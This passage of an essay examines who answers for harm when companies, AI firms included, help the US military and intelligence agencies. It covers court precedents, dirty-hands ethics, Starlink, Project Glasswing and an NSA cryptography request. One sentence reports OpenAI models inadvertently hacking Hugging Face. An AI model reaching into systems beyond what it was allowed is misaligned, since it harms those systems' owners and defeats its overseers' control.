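People whom the military has attacked face a further obstacle. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and several companies that had helped to build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims. It reasoned that in wartime the law imposes no duty of reasonable care towards people against whom the military directs force, even by mistake, and that this also protects the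 weapons' makers. *Koohi* is the closest precedent for a claim against Palantir over Minab, and it is unfavourable to the families.

### Abu Ghraib and Bagram

Courts sometimes hold contractors responsible. CACI, an American company, supplied civilian interrogators to the Army at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Three Iraqi former detainees sued the company in 2008, alleging that its interrogators had conspired with soldiers to have them abused. CACI argued that the Army controlled the interrogators and was therefore responsible for them. The first jury could not reach a verdict. In November 2024 a second jury awarded the three men $42 million, including $33 million in punitive damages, and CACI appealed.

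This came much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than anything that has followed Minab. The men told their story to a jury, CACI had to respond, and the jury imposed a penalty. But the verdict came sixteen years after the men sued, and the award was only about half a per cent of CACI's revenue for the year. The Supreme Court has also repeatedly narrowed the eighteenth-century statute on violations of international law that the men relied on. An AI supplier would be harder to sue this way, since a software engineer in California is much further from the victim than an interrogator in the same prison.

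The Supreme Court dealt with a less direct kind of fault in *Hencely v. Fluor*, decided in 2026. Fluor ran services at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. In 2016 an Afghan man working there under Fluor's supervision built a suicide vest on the base and killed five people with it. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered severe brain injuries. The Army's investigation found that Fluor had not supervised the man properly. Hencely sued, and Fluor argued that state negligence law did not apply in a war zone. The lower courts agreed with Fluor.

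The Supreme Court held that federal law did not block Hencely's claim, since the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. A contractor can therefore no longer assume that working beside soldiers protects it from claims about its own carelessness. If an AI company ignored the Pentagon's testing rules and a faulty update injured American troops, the soldiers' lawyers would cite *Hencely*.

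The decision helps the Minab families less. They would have to identify something Palantir did or failed to do without the military's approval, and show that it contributed to the strike. They can hardly do that without the contract and the Pentagon's findings, both of which the government can try to keep out of court as state secrets. The reasoning in *Koohi* may still defeat their claims, because their relatives died in an American attack, whereas Hencely was an American soldier injured by an enemy.

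### The telephone companies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without the warrants the law normally required, and telephone companies helped. When newspapers revealed the programme in 2005, customers sued AT&T and other companies, and in 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case against AT&T. His court eventually handled more than forty such lawsuits together.

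Congress ended the lawsuits with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The act required a judge to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request saying that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. The attorney general could also certify that the company had not helped at all, and the public did not have to learn which certificate applied. The judge could check only whether substantial evidence supported the certificate, and could do so in secret. The judge hearing the cases dismissed them in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

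The Act can be read as a late grant of authority. The companies had acted on written assurances in a national emergency, and the elected legislature later decided that they should not suffer for it. Agency law allows something similar. If an estate agent sells a house without permission, the owner can ratify the sale afterwards, and the law then treats the sale as the owner's own.

But a person who ratifies an act normally has to know the material facts, and most members of Congress knew few details of the programme. The Act also did not declare that the surveillance had been lawful. The Senate Intelligence Committee had reported that every letter of assurance but one cited the attorney general's view that the activities were lawful, while one, covering less than sixty days, relied on the president's own lawyer. A court might have asked whether a careful company would have accepted that letter,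 but Congress made it unnecessary for any court to decide.

The Act is therefore better understood as removing a forum for holding the companies to account. Its defenders reasonably argued that the officials who asked for the help should answer for it, rather than the companies that gave it, and this would have been a good answer if the officials had then done so. The Act did order inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to review the programme, and they published a short unclassified report in 2009. But customers who sued the agencies spent more than a decade in court and lost, largely because of the state secrets privilege.

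The precedent is comforting for an AI executive because it suggests that a company that helps the government in an emergency, and keeps the letter, may never be held liable. But an executive whom Congress has excused from answering for the harm cannot also claim to have accepted the penalty that Walzer wanted for leaders with dirty hands.

*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration defended Elon Musk's data centre in a federal lawsuit, saying that the military had used his company's AI to enable strikes on Iran. The administration thus treated the company's part in a war as a reason to protect its business at home. This is a much weaker form of protection than the 2008 Act, because the case does not concern harm in Iran.

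### Who has paid

| Case | How the government answered | How the companies answered | Cost to the companies | Cost to their executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school, 2026 | No findings published; no public reply to the House letter | Palantir and Amodei answered journalists | No known penalty | None known |
| Marine helicopter, 1983 | The family could not sue it | Defended the design in court | $725,000 award, overturned on appeal | None |
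| Iranian airliner, 1988 | Published an investigation; later paid the families $61.8 million | The court dismissed the claims before trial | None | None |
| Abu Ghraib, 2003–04 | Published investigations; courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers | CACI defended itself before two juries | $42 million verdict, which CACI appealed | None |
| Bagram bombing, 2016 | Published an investigation that criticised Fluor | Fluor must defend the soldier's claim | Not yet decided | None |
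| Telephone surveillance, from 2001 | Inspectors general reported; lawsuits against agencies failed | Immunity ended the lawsuits | Legal fees | None for helping |

Jack London, CACI's chief executive at the time of the Abu Ghraib abuses, ran the company until 2007, chaired it until he died in 2021 and published a book defending it. Joseph Nacchio of Qwest, the only telephone executive discussed here who went to prison, was convicted of insider trading. He said he had refused the National Security Agency's request because he thought it was illegal, and that the government had withheld contracts from Qwest to punish the refusal. He never proved that the government had retaliated.

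Courts elsewhere have held executives personally liable. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death for knowingly supplying the SS with poison gas to kill people. The court acquitted the firm's technician, who had no control over its sales. In 2005 a Dutch court sent the trader Frans van Anraat to prison for selling Saddam Hussein's government the raw materials for mustard gas. The three convicted men knowingly helped with atrocities that nobody could call necessary, and they were tried only after the governments they had supplied had fallen. It is much harder to find a case in which a government still in power let the chief executive of one of its own suppliers be held personally liable for harm done in work it had approved.

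Prison would usually be the wrong punishment for an executive who acted in good faith. A company's board or the Pentagon could impose milder penalties without a trial, such as the loss of a bonus, a security clearance or a job. Neither is publicly known to have done so over Minab. Radeljić distinguishes the professional responsibility of technologists and contractors from the personal responsibility of individuals, but the law mostly doesn't enforce either against the people at the top. When a company pays damages, its shareholders bear the cost, including those who had never heard of the contract.

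### How to tell whether AI makes it worse

Slow and partial answers are nothing new in military contracting, so Minab alone cannot show that AI partnerships are worse than other arrangements. A fairer comparison is with a similar disaster in which no AI supplier was at issue, such as the American gunship attack in October 2015 that killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Less than seven months later, the military published its investigation and announced that it had disciplined sixteen people. It also made small payments to the victims' families. Many critics thought this response far too lenient, but the military had explained the attack and punished some of those involved.

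Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon has not even published an explanation. Maven may not be the reason, since the war is still going on, the death toll is much higher, and the reported delay until after the elections suggests ordinary political caution. If the Pentagon is just as slow to publish findings on later strikes in which AI played no part, the partnership is probably not to blame. If it publishes those promptly but withholds findings on strikes that involved a supplier's software, the critics will have much better evidence.

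The content of the Minab findings will matter as much as their date. Useful findings would show what Maven displayed about the school, what Palantir had told users it could check, and who decided that nobody needed to look again. They would also show whether Claude was involved, which Amodei cannot say. A general finding of "overreliance" would let each side keep blaming the other.

In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Rutter, a retired Army officer, proposes a standing panel of company experts, commanders, members of Congress and civil-liberties advocates. The panel would set binding rules, including audits before any AI system enters combat. One weakness is that companies on the panel would help write the rules for their own products. But an audit before the war would have recorded what Maven could and could not catch.

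Congress could act sooner. After the Republicans' defeats in the November midterms, committees in the new Congress may be more willing to compel testimony about Minab. If they call only generals, Palantir can keep answering through a spokesperson. A committee that questioned Palantir's executives under oath, alongside the officers who used Maven, would be the first public body to hear both the company and the military explain the same strike.

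## Who judges that national security makes a wrong necessary

No official has defended the destruction of the Minab school as a necessary wrong. Published accounts describe it as a mistake or as recklessness, and an inquiry can still establish who was at fault. A plea of dirty hands is harder to examine, because the person making it admits the act but claims that nothing less would have protected the country, and somebody has to judge whether that claim is true.

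Executives and officials often support a plea of necessity by saying that China will lead in AI if American companies hold back. They have also cited more specific dangers, including nuclear war and a wave of AI-enabled hacking.

### Whether the race with China meets either threshold

Under Walzer's 1973 standard, a wrong is necessary if a leader cannot secure an important public good without doing wrong. A supreme emergency requires a close and horrifying danger to a community's survival.

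The rivalry with China could produce cases that meet the 1973 standard. Suppose an AI company learns that foreign spies are about to steal a model that can disable power grids, and that it can stop them only by secretly reading its employees' private messages for a week. The company could make a serious argument for doing so if it had good evidence that the theft was near, the harm definite and the wrong limited.

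The general claim that China will otherwise lead does not meet even the 1973 standard, because it leaves open what any particular wrong would achieve. Suppose giving an agency ten million people's medical records raised the chance of the United States staying ahead from 70 to 71 per cent. In 70 cases out of 100 the country would have stayed ahead without the records, and in 29 it would have fallen behind even with them, so the wrong would change the outcome in only one. It might be useful, but calling it necessary would be an exaggeration.

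Establishing a supreme emergency would take much more evidence. China would have to be close to overtaking the United States, able to use its lead to destroy or enslave other countries, and likely to do so. The first point is the easiest to support. Wheatley reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026) that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the American ones.

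The second point is far more speculative. Some writers expect powerful AI to give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way on everything, indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, since the leading country would also have to limit the harm from its rivals' retaliation to a tolerable level. If China took the lead, for example, it would still face the American nuclear arsenal.

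Defenders of the claim can answer that a way of life is at stake as well as lives. Coady, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that Walzer conflates the two. A massacre ends a community, but many communities have survived foreign occupation with a changed way of life and reduced freedoms. Coady doubts that avoiding such an outcome would justify killing innocent people. Losing the lead in a technology is a much smaller loss than occupation.

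A better argument for urgency is that the last chance to prevent the harm may come soon even if the harm is years away, because a small lead in AI could compound into a large one. Walzer's test, developed with bombers and invasions in mind, does not handle this possibility well. But anyone who relies on this argument needs evidence of when the chance will disappear, because without a date a leader can declare the same emergency every year. Walzer thought Britain's emergency ended once it had other ways to win the war, but nobody has said what would end an emergency over AI.

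Walzer noticed a similar problem with terrorists who plead last resort. He called their resort to terror "ideologically last, not last in an actual series of actions". An executive who claims there was no alternative should be able to list the alternatives the company tried.

If fear of the other side's lead justifies grave wrongs, it justifies them for Chinese officials too, perhaps even the preventive war that Patell and Guest worry about.

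Warnings about hacking describe a closer danger. In June 2026 a joint statement by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, put the timeline for AI-powered attacks at months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in an August letter OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies gave organisations a similar deadline and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. A danger like that could meet the 1973 standard, but much of what an imminent threat requires wrongs nobody. The letter, for example, asked organisations to secure their systems.

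### Musk and Starlink

The best-known case of an executive judging such a danger concerns satellites rather than AI. In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones used Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and lost their connection near the coast.

In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of Crimea. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying he had mistaken a refusal under an existing policy for a new order. The corrected version is more likely to be right, though it depends heavily on what Musk told Isaacson.

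This episode is often confused with another. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in late September 2022 in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian forces were advancing. Troops lost communications, and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Musk had said earlier in 2025 that he would never turn Starlink off in Ukraine. Both reports could be true, since Reuters described him withdrawing coverage and the other report described him declining to provide it.

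The difference affects how much Musk has to justify. He declined to take part in an attack when he refused to extend the service to Crimea, much as Amodei declined to supply Claude for two purposes. Cutting off soldiers who were already relying on the service would have put them in danger without warning, which would be a serious wrong unless something grave required it.

According to Isaacson, Musk's reason was that the Russian ambassador in Washington had told him an attack on Crimea could bring a nuclear response. President Biden was also worried, and said publicly that October that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. If Musk's fear was correct, the danger would meet any threshold Walzer has proposed. But the ambassador had an obvious interest in stopping the attack. When Ukraine did strike the fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones at the end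 of October, Russia suspended a grain-export agreement for a few days and fired missiles at Ukrainian cities, but it did not use a nuclear weapon. One attack cannot show that the risk in September was negligible, but it does show that a single warning was weak evidence.

Musk claimed no public mandate. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and later added that American sanctions had barred the service in Crimea. He also said that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn the service on but received none, so the president could probably have overruled him. But the Pentagon had no contract for Starlink in Ukraine until 2023, and the Ukrainian commanders whose soldiers bore the risk could only ask. Kris calls this a "governance gap", in which companies hold more of the power over national security while only the state answers to voters.

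### Anthropic and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had more time and much better information when it made its decision in April 2026. It had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic gave the model only to organisations it chose, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The first members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. About forty other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

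Anthropic knew the model better than any outsider did. The company says it had shown that the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Organisations without access to the model had little choice but to take the company's word for this.

Anthropic could choose which banks and software makers would be protected first because it owned the model. No American law required it to get approval for its list, and an organisation it left out had nowhere to appeal. Government officials could object, but the Pentagon had just declared the company a supply chain risk and was defending that decision in court.

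Withholding a hacking tool from the public wrongs nobody, so Glasswing is a doubtful case of dirty hands. The people with the best complaint are those who depend on software that no Glasswing member maintained, such as patients at a small hospital with an old records system. Anthropic had made the danger to them more urgent by building the model. But the restriction was short, because in June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. The restriction also gave defenders time to fix the flaws that made it necessary. Governments that ration a scarce vaccine usually publish who will get it first and why, and Anthropic could have been held to the same standard.

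### The request to stop cryptography research

Later in 2026 it became much harder to tell who was making the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing models they had not yet released when their researchers discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. Both companies told the government. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026).

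In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

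Other accounts conflict with this impression. Wheatley, summarising a Reuters report of 6 December, wrote that both companies and Google had paused, and that Anthropic had done so as early as October. VandeHei, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), thought it unclear whether all three had. On 8 December the agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). But DiMolfetta noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

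It made sense for the companies and intelligence officials to talk, because each knew something the other did not. The companies understood the weaknesses and, VandeHei reports, believed they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power. Intelligence officials knew more about foreign code-breakers, and some feared that China would steal the work.

It is less clear what authority anyone acted on. The agency reportedly made a request, and nobody has pointed to a statute behind it. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies of their promises in the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes this September agreement as voluntary and concerned with internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies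 said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", which leaves unclear who made the final decision.

The companies could formally refuse, but doing so may have harmed them, since VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several models in what he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". According to Wheatley, the agency is also considering whether to require security clearances for this research and demand to see any code-breaking discovery first. There is no public sign that a court or a congressional committee reviewed the request.

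Those who rely on the weakened cryptography have grounds for complaint, because they did not know about the flaws while a code-breaking agency did. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Wheatley, said that outsiders can never tell whether the agency's "sword or the shield" is in charge. A short silence while defenders prepare is normal practice in computer security and probably wrongs nobody. A longer one that let the agency exploit the flaws would need a much stronger justification. The companies say the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", so on their own account there was no supreme emergency. Private discussions had been going on since the summer, which was ample time for someone independent to look at the evidence.

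### Hall's case against pleading necessity

The political theorist Edward Hall thinks the whole idea of dirty hands encourages people to judge such cases badly. In *Seductions of Power* (2026), he asks whom the theory is supposed to advise.

If politicians are to judge necessity, a responsible one will know how often leaders have invoked it falsely. Security officials who ask for permission to torture a prisoner will say, as they always do, that this time it really is necessary. The standard example of the hidden bomb assumes that they have the right prisoner and that torture will produce the truth quickly. Real officials can only suspect the first, and the evidence is strongly against the second. Politicians also have reason to doubt themselves. Weber called vanity the mortal enemy of good political conduct, and Hall finds the theory of dirty hands seductive because it presents the wrongdoer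 as a martyr who ruins himself for everyone else. A politician who took this seriously would resist nearly every claim of necessity and be slow to bypass the institutions that protect the public from one person's bad judgement.

If the theory is meant for citizens, Hall thinks it weakens the suspicion they need to have of power. To apply it, they would also have to distinguish a necessary wrong from an ordinary one, and governments seldom release enough information for them to do so.

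Hall writes about holders of high office who use force, but much of his argument also applies to executives. Musk could hold the flattering belief that he had personally prevented a nuclear war. Executives also have a financial motive that ministers usually lack. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and investors may pay more for a company that seems indispensable to the nation.

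Defenders of the theory have a good reply from Bernard Williams, whom Hall quotes. Williams thought that only politicians who feel that a necessary wrong is still wrong have much chance of avoiding it when it is unnecessary. An executive who had never heard of dirty hands might not become more cautious, and might simply say that the act was not wrong, as executives have generally done when describing their military work. Hall admits that his arguments are not decisive, and that a politician who refuses ever to consider force can be self-indulgent.

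Hall's objection is strongest against people who use the theory to give themselves permission beforehand, and weaker when others use it afterwards to demand an admission and repair. Those demands still require the information Hall says citizens lack. He replies that if the lesson is only that democracies should be more open, nobody needed the theory to learn it. That may be true, but the theory also specifies that an executive who claims a wrong was necessary has to disclose the wrong, the people it harmed and the evidence that no alternative would have worked.

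### Whether expertise gives executives authority

Executives can answer that somebody has to make these judgements and that they understand the technology better than officials do. In April 2026, Anthropic plainly understood its own model better than officials did. Without the company's help, officials would probably have drawn up a worse Glasswing list.

The philosopher David Estlund gives the standard response in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon who knows that a patient needs an operation still may not perform it against the patient's will. Her knowledge gives her a duty to explain the danger and the alternatives, but the patient decides. Similarly, a company that discovers a flaw in widely used cryptography has a duty to tell people who can act on it, and to disclose how uncertain the company is and what it stands to gain.

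Deciding whether a wrong is necessary also involves several judgements, and executives are experts on only some of them. They may know what a model can do, but they are unlikely to know how Russia would respond to an attack on its fleet, and they cannot learn from technical training how many wrongful arrests a country should accept to prevent a bombing. Even their knowledge of their own products has limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

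Knowledge can give someone temporary authority when nobody else can act in time. An engineer who sees a dam about to burst may open the gates and flood a farmer's field without waiting for the water minister. She should choose the most reversible step that will work, call the minister at once and hand over the decision. For the same reason, a company that discovers its model is helping an attacker may cut off the attacker's account. But Anthropic and OpenAI had months to discuss cryptography with the government, so their expertise gave them little more than a duty to inform. They seem to have met that duty to the executive branch, but not to Congress or the public.

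### Working to end the necessity

Coady also requires anyone who pleads necessity to try to change the circumstances that created it. Discussions of dirty hands tend to treat those circumstances as fixed, although leaders can often change them. His example is a politician who inherits an unjust war and continues it briefly because more innocent people would die if she withdrew immediately. She should use the time to end the war, and then change the policies and alliances that led to it. If she makes no such effort, her appeal to necessity "should ring hollow".

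Glasswing does fairly well by this standard, because each flaw a member repaired reduced the need for secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI also plan to move their own systems to cryptography without the same weaknesses, and to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

The race with China is a harder test. An executive who says that competition forces the company to do wrong should be working to make the competition less dangerous. Patell and Guest describe steps the American government could take, such as publicly committing not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, or writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules for how models behave. Companies currently write those rules, so they could begin the second step themselves. No single company can end the race, and Coady does not require success. But an executive who uses the race as an excuse while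 lobbying only to win it has not made the kind of effort Coady asks for.

### A check that both sides could accept

People who think a partnership can give executives a public mandate need a public body to confirm that the wrong is necessary, while critics who think partnership blurs responsibility need someone who can question both the company and the agency. A single institution could do both jobs if it were independent of the company and the agency and could see secret evidence.

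Britain already has something similar for telecommunications companies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can order a company to take steps for national security only if a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, approves the minister's conclusion that the order is necessary and proportionate. The company can ask for a review, in which a board that includes people from industry and the intelligence agencies examines the technical demands. The main weakness is secrecy, because a company usually may not reveal that it has received an order. The public heard through press reports in 2025 that the government had demanded access to encrypted data that Apple stored for its users.

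An American version for AI would need its own technical staff, so it did not have to rely on the company's account of the model or the agency's account of the enemy. It would also need a lawyer with security clearance to argue for the people who would be harmed, since they could not attend. The company and the agency would have to name the wrong, state how close the danger was and list the alternatives they had tried. Approval would expire after, say, sixty days. In an emergency, the company and the agency could act first and apply for approval within three days. A congressional committee would receive every decision, and the public would see the decisions once secrecy was no longer needed.

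Under this arrangement, the minister or agency head and the judge, rather than executives, would decide whether the wrong was necessary. The dilemma of mandate and choice would remain, but an executive who went ahead with approval could at least show that someone without a stake in the contract had examined the claim of necessity. A company would still be free to decline the work.

Such a body could not have ruled on the Sevastopol attack in the hours available, but it could have reviewed SpaceX's coverage policy beforehand, when there was time to ask what American intelligence agencies thought of the ambassador's warning. In the cryptography case, the pause began in October, so a sixty-day limit would have expired by the end of December. The National Security Agency would then have had to show a judge why the research still could not resume.
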